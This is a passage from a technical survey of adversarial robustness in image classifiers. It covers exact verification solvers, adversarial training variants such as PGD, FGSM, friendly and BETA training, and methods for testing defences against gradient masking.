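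Marro and Lombardi suggest that the step from NP to $\Sigma_2^P$ helps to explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. That is possible, but gradient masking and weak testing would be enough to explain it, since both can make defences look strong until someone attacks them properly.

For some simpler classifiers, the worst case can be found exactly. Linear classifiers have the closed form given earlier. For classifiers that decide by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, which can include squares and products of two inputs, Marro and Lombardi report that a polynomial-time algorithm either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. In the original paper, *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019), Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan can learn robust linear classifiers without any loss, but from degree 2 upwards their method has to give up some of the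 robustness it aims for. They prove that avoiding this loss is NP-hard.

### Exact solvers

Exact solvers try to avoid going through the patterns one by one. One approach is mixed-integer programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input $u$ and output $v$, and let $C$ be a constant larger than $u$ can ever be in size. A variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1 records whether the unit is on:

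$$v \ge 0,\qquad v \ge u,\qquad v \le u + C(1-b),\qquad v \le C\,b$$

These constraints force $v=u$ when $b=1$, and force $v=0$ and $u \le 0$ when $b=0$. With one such set per ReLU, the solver can search for the lowest margin or the smallest change that causes an error.

Another approach is *branch and bound*. The solver computes a quick-to-compute lower limit on the margin over a whole region, and splits the region only if that limit allows an error. In the one-input network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2)$ is at most 1.2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6)$ is at most 0.4. If both reached their maximum at once, the margin would be $1-0.6-1.6=-1.2$. No single $d$ does this, so the limit is lower than the true minimum, but because it is negative, the solver splits the range at $d=-0.6$. To the right of that point, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6)$ is zero and the margin is at least 0.4, so the solver discards that side.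 To the left, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2)$ is zero, and the margin falls in a straight line to the error at $d=-1$.

In a large network, discarding one region can eliminate an enormous number of patterns, but the solver can do this only if the quickly computed limits are tight enough. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the region into smaller ones.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their solver on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. Today's solvers can do much more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the competition's winner, a branch-and-bound solver called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding counterexamples for 1,182 and proofs for 1,982.

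The competition networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker can change just one pixel. The vision transformers had to be unusually small, and their perturbation sets had a radius of only 1/255. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verification becomes difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons.

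Even on moderate networks, the last few percent of checks can take a very long time. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, it left 14.3% of the images undecided. That network's certified accuracy was 60.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

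The competition also gives a rough idea of how many errors PGD misses. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for errors only with PGD and then tries a quick proof without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. Some of the gap may arise because SuperSimple entered only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered 24. The problems also aren't a fair sample of trained networks. Several benchmark designers removed problems on which PGD easily found an error, and one benchmark was designed to hide counterexamples from PGD.

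Results described as "exact" can also be wrong, because solvers have bugs and computers round numbers. The competition organizers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equivalent check for most claimed proofs. One of the stronger tools returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN returned one. Ladner and colleagues hope that solvers will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

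### Attacking every input before answering

Marro and Lombardi's defence, *Counter-Attack*, runs an exact attack on each input before the classifier answers. If the attack finds an input within $\epsilon$ that the classifier labels differently, the system flags the original input and passes it to a person or a slower model.

The method works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to an image $x'$ with a different label. Then $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label, so an exact attack on $x'$ succeeds and the system flags $x'$. An attacker limited to $\epsilon$ therefore cannot get a wrong answer past this check.

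An attacker who can go further than $\epsilon$ needs a wrong answer that is itself robust:

$$\exists\, x' \in B_{\epsilon'}(x):\;\; f(x') \neq f(x)\;\text{ and }\; \forall\, x'' \in B_\epsilon(x'):\; f(x'') = f(x')$$

Here $B_r(x)$ is the set of inputs within $r$ of $x$, and $\epsilon'$ is larger than $\epsilon$. The attacker now has to solve a "there exists, for all" problem, which Marro and Lombardi prove is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. The defender only has to run an attack, which is NP-hard. This reverses the asymmetry they found for training.

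The reversal may matter little in practice. In the one-input network, errors begin below $d=-0.85$. With a Counter-Attack radius of 0.1, the system flags an input at $-0.9$ but accepts one at $-0.97$, so an attacker only has to move the input slightly further. Marro and Lombardi expect such attacks to be easy when the attacker's radius is much larger than $\epsilon$. The system also flags any unaltered image that lies close to another class, and an attacker who only wants to cause delays can trigger flags at will.

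Computation time is another obstacle, since each answer requires an exact attack. A heuristic attack, which may miss the nearest error, would be faster but would weaken the guarantee. Every flag would still be justified, but an unflagged input might have a nearby error that the attack missed. How often that happens depends on how close heuristic attacks come to the exact answer.

### Comparing attacks with exact answers

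Marro and Lombardi measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change to an image that makes a network label it differently. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine networks for each dataset, using three designs and three training methods, two of which were forms of adversarial training with PGD. For each image and network, they recorded the smallest change found by any of seven heuristic attacks, one of which was uniform random noise. They then used a mixed-integer solver, MIPVerify, to search for the true minimum. The resulting collection of adversarial examples is called *UG100*.

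The heuristic attacks came close. They can only overestimate the true distance, and these are the average overestimates:

| Attack settings | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Balanced (faster) | 4.65% | 2.04% |

With the strong settings, the error was smaller than 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image, for about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The faster settings did about as well and took roughly eight hours on a desktop with a modest graphics card. The full experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network.

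An overestimate of 4% would usually have little effect on measured robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, an attack that always overestimated by 4% would miss only images whose closest error lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. The overestimates were also consistent. A straight line fitted to the heuristic distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true ones, so a tester could correct for most of the error.

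These results are the best direct evidence that gradient attacks come close to the true worst case, but they apply to very small networks, the largest with about 80,000 parameters. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly, far fewer than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Marro and Lombardi kept their networks small because the exact solver slows down sharply with size and depth. Nobody can repeat the comparison on networks too large for exact solvers, where testers most need to know the gap.

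Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the exact solver had not proved that it had found the closest error, on average 11.95% of MNIST examples and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 examples. These images may have been hard for the heuristic attacks too, in which case the averages are too favourable. Averages can also hide a few images on which every attack misses a much closer error, and an attacker needs only one such image.

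None of the three training methods was designed to hide gradients, so the experiment leaves out the networks on which gradient attacks are most likely to fail, such as the reward-trained classifier described earlier. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results might not hold for other defences.

The figures also don't measure how well the search works during adversarial training. Marro and Lombardi kept the best result from seven attacks, whereas training usually uses one short PGD run per image. They also measured the distance to the nearest error, while the inner maximization is a search for the highest loss within a fixed distance. An attack can find the nearest error almost exactly and still miss a much higher loss elsewhere in the perturbation set.

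## Training on the examples the search finds

Once the attack has returned a perturbed image, adversarial training treats it like any other training example. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, each training step works like this:

1. Take a small batch of images and their correct labels.
2. Keep the network's parameters fixed and run the attack on each image, usually with several PGD steps.
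3. Compute the loss on each perturbed image, still with its original label, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

The perturbation found in step 2 determines which parameters change in step 4. To see this in the one-input network, call its two coefficients $a$ and $b$:

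$$m(d) = 1 - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2) - b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6), \qquad a = 0.5,\; b = 4$$

Let the loss be $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy for two labels. PGD starts at $d=0$ and ends at $d=1$, where the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. The ReLU that $b$ multiplies outputs zero there, so the gradient is 0.48 for $a$ and zero for $b$. With a learning rate of 0.5, $a$ drops to 0.26 and the loss at $d=1$ falls to 0.41, but the loss at $d=-1$ is still 1.04. As long as the search keeps ending at $d=1$, training will leave $b$ at 4 and won't fix the error at $d=-1$.

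If the search had returned the true worst case, $d=-1$, the same training step would have lowered $b$ to 3.87. About fourteen such steps would remove the error.

Random starts help here because a fifth of them lead to $d=-1$, so training adjusts $b$ in about one step out of five. Random starts also help in the 100-input network, even though practically no PGD run finds the hidden error there. Each run still leaves about 20 of the inputs at $-1$, and training lowers those inputs' coefficients $b_i$. Different runs leave different inputs at $-1$, so every $b_i$ eventually falls far enough to remove the error, even though the search never found it. This works because the 100 parts are independent, unlike the parts of a real network.

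### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 ignores a complication. Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, yet the gradient treats the perturbation as fixed. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s says when this is legitimate. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and $\phi$ for its worst case:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} g(\theta,\delta)$$

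Suppose that $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded, and that $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously. If the parameters start to move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, called $\delta^*$, this simplifies to

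$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

So a developer who has found the unique worst case can hold it fixed and compute the gradient as usual.

Deep networks don't meet these conditions exactly. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) notes that ReLUs put kinks in the loss, where its gradient can jump. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks have zero volume, so training should almost never land on one.

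A bigger problem is that PGD may return only a local maximum. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the theorem then doesn't strictly apply, although training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set $\mathcal{S}'$ in which the local maximum is the global one. In the one-input network, $\mathcal{S}'$ could be the range from $-0.2$ to $1$. The theorem then guarantees that training at $d=1$ lowers the worst loss in that range, but not that it lowers the loss at $d=-1$.

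An inexact search can also stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give the example

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\; \max(\theta x', 0)^2$$

At $\theta=1$ the worst input is $x'=1$, with a loss of 1. But the loss has zero slope at $x'=0$, so a gradient search that starts there does not move. The loss at $x'=0$ is zero for every $\theta$, so training on that input gives $\theta$ no gradient.

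Even if the search finds an exact worst-case perturbation, training on it may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that if $\bar\delta$ is any maximizer and the gradient of the loss at $\bar\delta$ with respect to the parameters isn't zero, moving the parameters against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum.

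Suppose a network has two parameters, $p$ and $q$, and two possible perturbations, with losses $1+p+3q$ and $1+p-3q$. At $p=q=0$ both losses are 1, so an exact search may return either perturbation. If it returns the first, a small training step might move $p$ to $-0.01$ and $q$ to $-0.03$. The first loss falls to 0.90, but the second rises to 1.08, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step in the same direction would still raise it, but by less. Lowering $p$ alone would have reduced both losses.

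In their proof, Mądry and colleagues correctly showed that moving *along* the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but wrongly concluded that moving against it must lower that loss. At a tie, the worst-case loss has a kink and can rise in both directions. For example, the absolute value $|x|$, which equals the maximum of $x\delta$ for $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, rises in both directions from $x=0$. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, uses this counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023).

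Latorre and colleagues proposed DDi, which combines the gradients of several adversarial examples into a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same idea for language data. On CIFAR-10, DDi made robustness rise faster early in training and kept training more stable. But PGD training still gave better results on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher remarks that the lack of a guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The maxima that PGD never finds are probably a more serious problem than ties between the ones it does find.

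### How training defeats a one-step attack

Training on FGSM examples can fail much more dramatically. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network once on FGSM examples and once on seven-step PGD examples, and then attacked both at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy after FGSM training | Accuracy after PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.1% | 56.1% |
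| Small random step, then FGSM | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| FGSM examples made on an ordinary network | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| Seven-step PGD | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on its own FGSM examples than on unaltered images, probably because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation's pattern can reveal the label. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues called this *label leaking*.

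FGSM examples made on an ordinary network were much more damaging to the FGSM-trained network than examples made from its own gradients. Training had made those gradients poor guides to damaging inputs, a problem called gradient masking. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how this happens. A network can develop sharp curvature in its loss around the training images instead of becoming robust, so a single FGSM step no longer finds a damaging input. This may be much easier to learn than robustness.

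Tramèr and colleagues proposed *ensemble adversarial training*, which generates some of the training examples by attacking other networks whose parameters stay fixed. Changes to the network being trained can't weaken these attacks, so masking its own gradients doesn't help. The method made ImageNet classifiers more robust to examples transferred from other networks, and one of these classifiers won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. But later attacks that transfer better significantly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. Examples made on other networks may also be much easier than the hardest ones for the network being trained.

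#### Catastrophic overfitting

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter (2020) revived one-step training in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They started FGSM at a random point in the perturbation set, took a step of $1.25\epsilon$, and clipped any change larger than $\epsilon$. With this method, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes to about 45% accuracy under PGD. Their network's accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack suite is 43.21%, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

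Wong, Rice and Kolter also described how such training can suddenly collapse. Within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They called this *catastrophic overfitting*. Cevher lists results for an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network before and after the collapse:

| Test | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.96% | 75.43% |
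| 10-step PGD | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| 40-step PGD | 42.66% | 1.62% |
| Auto-PGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

At the end of training, the network still classified 94.22% of FGSM examples correctly, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no reason to stop training.

This can happen, for example, because FGSM tests the network only at the end of its step. If the network is correct on the original image and at the full-size perturbation but wrong halfway between them, FGSM training would not find the error. PGD passes through smaller perturbations and can stop at one.

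To detect a collapse, Wong, Rice and Kolter ran PGD regularly on a small batch of training images. This takes little compute, and a developer who sees the accuracy fall can stop training and return to the last good checkpoint.

Preventing the collapse is harder. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion (2020) found that a random start doesn't reliably prevent it, especially at larger radii. They argued that randomness helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. After a step of $1.25\epsilon$ from a uniform random start, a pixel ends up an average of $0.86\epsilon$ from its original value in the direction of its slope, whereas plain FGSM always moves it by $\epsilon$.

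They also found that, when a network collapses, its input gradients at nearby points stop agreeing with each other. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random member of $\mathcal{S}$. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, which is when FGSM's straight-line approximation is most reliable. GradAlign prevented the collapse at radii where a random start failed, but its extra gradient computations reduce the speed advantage of one-step training.

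Taking a second step also helps: the largest gain in the step-by-step measurements by Gowal and colleagues came between one PGD step and two.

### Is the hardest example the best one to train on?

The collapse of one-step training suggests that a stronger search is always better. Several groups dispute this, and their objections differ.

#### Stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that the hardest examples can damage training. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified an image, and can push the image far into the region the network assigns to another class. When they plotted the outputs of an intermediate layer, the hardest examples from two classes were heavily mixed. Training a network to separate them may reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

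Their alternative, *friendly adversarial training*, changes only the point at which PGD stops. PGD still runs for $K$ steps if the image stays correctly classified, but once the image is misclassified, it takes at most $\tau$ more steps, where $\tau$ is a small number such as 0, 1, 2 or 3. Setting $\tau=K$ gives standard adversarial training.

In the one-input network, with small steps and $\tau=0$, an attack that starts at $d=-0.8$ stops just past $-0.85$, where the errors begin, instead of continuing to $-1$. Training there still lowers $b$, so the errors begin closer to $-1$. Once no errors remain, PGD runs to $-1$ again. The method therefore postpones training on the hardest example until the network can classify it correctly. But it uses the same gradients as ordinary PGD, so it is no better at reaching $-1$ when it starts at $d=0$.

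Zhang and colleagues observed that PGD needed more steps to cause an error as training went on. Early in training it needed far fewer than the limit, which saved computation.

They compared friendly training with standard adversarial training and with *dynamic adversarial training*, the method that *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* introduced. All the figures are for a wide CIFAR-10 network attacked at a radius of 8/255:

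| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | Margin-type attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, training radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the same training radius as standard training, friendly training raised accuracy on unaltered images by two points and barely changed robustness. Doubling friendly training's radius removed that gain but made the network about four points more accurate under PGD than standard training did. Standard training couldn't get the same benefit just by increasing its radius. On a smaller network, its robust accuracy dropped sharply once the radius exceeded about 0.06 (roughly 15/255).

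These results show that training on milder examples needn't reduce robustness, at least against the attacks in the table. The main tests used only FGSM, PGD and one margin-type attack, so the network could still be less robust against stronger ones. A gain under PGD can disappear under stronger attacks, as it did for the margin-loss network that Gowal and colleagues trained.

With $\tau=0$, networks were most accurate on unaltered images but less robust. Raising $\tau$ to about 2 improved robustness, but raising it further mostly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

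#### Strong examples later in training

Dynamic adversarial training treats the strength of the attack as something to vary over time. It measures how close an attack is to converging with a score that, for an $\ell_\infty$ set, is

$$c = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. The score is zero when no pixel has both a slope and room to move in the direction that raises the loss. The method accepts poorly converged examples at first and demands better ones as training continues. Its designers found that well-converged examples are essential for robustness late in training, but unnecessary early on and sometimes harmful.

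This is partly consistent with friendly training, since both methods begin with milder examples. They differ at the end of training, when dynamic training still seeks convergence on every image. At the same radius, dynamic training scored 2.6 points higher than friendly training under PGD, but 4.3 points lower on unaltered images.

A score of zero shows only that the search can go no further, not that the attack has found the worst case. In the one-input network, the score is zero at $d=-1$, at $d=1$ and everywhere on the flat part.

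#### Images near the decision boundary

The best strength may also depend on the image. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) describes a long-running disagreement about how to train on images that the network barely classifies correctly. Some methods give these images more weight in training, while others perturb them less.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and marking the images that an attack could still make it misclassify within a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They then trained again, either limiting the perturbations on these images to that smaller radius or removing them. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

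A plausible explanation is that the network can't learn to withstand full-radius perturbations of images that it misclassifies at a tenth of that radius, so training on the hardest versions of those images mostly adds noise. If so, a developer can use a weaker attack on the most vulnerable images, but needs the full-strength attack on images that the network could realistically learn to classify correctly under it.

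#### A different goal for the attacker

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) criticize the usual min-max objective. It defines a zero-sum game because the attacker maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes, but the developer ultimately wants to reduce the number of errors.

Developers can sensibly minimize cross-entropy in place of the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also limits errors. But an attacker can raise that bound without causing any errors. As the earlier example with three wrong labels showed, a correctly classified image can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one.

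Their method, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), therefore gives the attacker a separate goal:

1. For each wrong label $j$, search for the perturbation that maximizes $z_j - z_y$, the amount by which that label's score exceeds the correct label's.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest such difference.
3. Train the network to minimize cross-entropy on it.

If the searches were exact, BETA would find an error whenever one existed, but like other gradient searches, they can miss errors. BETA also needs one search per wrong label, which means nine for each CIFAR-10 image and 999 per image for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

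Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, reports results for several methods under five attacks. The table gives the lowest of the five figures, which comes closest to robust accuracy:

| Training method | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
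| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The PGD-trained network lost about four points of robustness by the end of training, a slower decline known as *robust overfitting*. BETA almost eliminated this decline, but at the best checkpoints, ten-step BETA was only 0.7 points more robust than ten-step PGD. A developer who monitors PGD training and keeps the best checkpoint could get most of the same robustness with a fraction of the compute, though with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

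Margin-loss training did poorly in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, which is further evidence against the idea that the attacker's loss is the main obstacle. This evidence is indirect, because BETA searches separately for every wrong label. So far, theory supports a non-zero-sum objective more strongly than the measurements do.

### What a network still gets wrong after training

All these methods train on inputs close to real images. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the rest of the input space. For each class, they defined the network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns at least a 90% probability of belonging to that class. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until that probability reached 90%.

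They measured the size of each set by its number of dimensions, in two ways. The *participation ratio* counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction of the samples, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent numbers are needed to specify a position within the set. With a limited number of samples, this estimate is too low for high-dimensional sets, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

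A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The results, averaged over the ten classes, were:

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network (0% robust accuracy) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |

The images that a standard network classifies as cats with high confidence vary in nearly every possible direction, and most of the ones Salvatore and colleagues sampled look like noise. For the most robust networks, the set of such images is far smaller, but its participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the images vary in, is still about 25 times that of real photographs.

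Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so any image is close to one that the network would classify as a cat with high confidence. In a simplified model where each set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

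They tested two predictions on 18 networks and found that more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets and that random noise images were further from those sets. The network trained by Wong, Rice and Kolter had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all of its samples looked like noise. One of the most robust networks, with 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

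The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink these sets as a side effect. The distances in the experiment are also much larger than in an ordinary attack. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, while the distances from random noise reached about 600. Salvatore and colleagues report that distance from noise is a good proxy for distance from real images, which makes the link more credible.

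The 90% threshold also weakens the comparison between networks. Robust networks typically give correct answers on test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give them more than 95%. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident predictions from the robust networks and routine ones from the standard network, which could account for part of the difference in dimension.

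The comparison with people is even less exact. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the human figure from photographs in the dataset, but people also recognise drawings of cats and photographs of cats covered in faint noise. The set of images that a person would call a cat must therefore be larger than the set of cat photographs, and the noisy photographs alone extend it slightly in all 3,072 directions. But nearly all the networks in the study still confidently classify pure noise as a cat, which people don't do.

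## Testing with attacks the model was not trained on

The FGSM-trained network described above classified 95% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD examples. Accuracy under the training attack can therefore be an almost worthless measure of robustness, so testers need *held-out attacks*, which the developer never used in training. Every attack in this section must stay within the radius the developer chose.

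### The test procedure

A sensible order is to begin with cheap general attacks and end with one built for the network in question:

1. Run the training attack with more steps, other step sizes and more restarts, until accuracy stops falling.
2. Repeat the search with other losses.
3. Run attacks that don't use the network's gradients, such as random search and examples made on other networks.
4. Study how the defence works and design an *adaptive attack* against it.

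Better attack settings alone can greatly lower a defence's measured accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested a defence that combines several CIFAR-10 networks trained to give diverse predictions. Its designers had run attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, and accuracy had stayed at 48%. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%, and another attack succeeded on all the remaining images.

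Changing the attack's loss can matter just as much. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attack on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while an attack on a margin-type loss lowered it to 41.2%. The network's predicted probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that nearly every entry in its cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero.

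In the 100-input network from earlier, a gradient-free attack can find the hidden error that 100,000 PGD restarts miss. A simple random search starts from the unaltered input and repeatedly picks one of the 100 values at random, replaces it with a random allowed value, and keeps the change if the average margin falls. After about 1,000 tries, the average margin drops below zero and the network makes a mistake. PGD can't cross the flat part between $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, but a random replacement can jump over it. The search is this quick only because the 100 parts are independent, so a failed random search on a real network proves little.

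The adaptive attack comes last because its designer needs to know the finished defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compare this attack to the final evaluation on test data. If the developer changes the defence in response, someone has to design a new attack for the new version.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Some results should make a tester distrust the gradient attacks that produced them. Athalye and colleagues list five:

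- **A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack.** Extra steps should only help, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- **An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one with access.** The second attacker has all the information the first one has.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.** It could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so its success rate should be 100%.
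- **Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- **A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.** The larger set contains every perturbation in the smaller one and many more.

The one-input network that FGSM training flattened shows several of these signs. PGD started at $d=0$ never moves, however large the allowed range. But values of $d$ from $-1$ to $-0.85$, which make up 7.5% of the original range, cause errors, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include one of them.

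Simple arithmetic can also show that an attack has failed. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right at most 10% of the time. The original attack must therefore have missed errors on about 30% of the images.

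Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case. The 100-input network passes most of the checks. PGD reaches lower margins than FGSM on average, sampling independent random points finds no errors, and PGD succeeds every time once the radius is large enough. A tester who relied on these three results would miss the error that the random search above finds in 1,000 tries.

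### Two re-examinations of published defences

Researchers learned to test this way after many defences failed. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the defence's design makes its gradients useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

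The gradients failed for three kinds of reason:

- The defence contained a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally but substituted a similar smooth function when computing gradients.
- The defence made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was wrong for the next. They averaged the gradient over many choices.
- The defence ran a long chain of computations that made the gradients vanish or explode. They bypassed the chain by approximating its gradient or by searching over a different set of variables.

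One of the seven, *thermometer encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). In the original paper, examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without access to the network did better than one with access. Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 30%. Training against a weak attack had left the encoded network less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training without the encoding and kept 47% in the same study.

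The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, and neither had obfuscated gradients. But one of them had claimed only about 16% accuracy at a radius of 0.015, so there was little for a new attack to refute.

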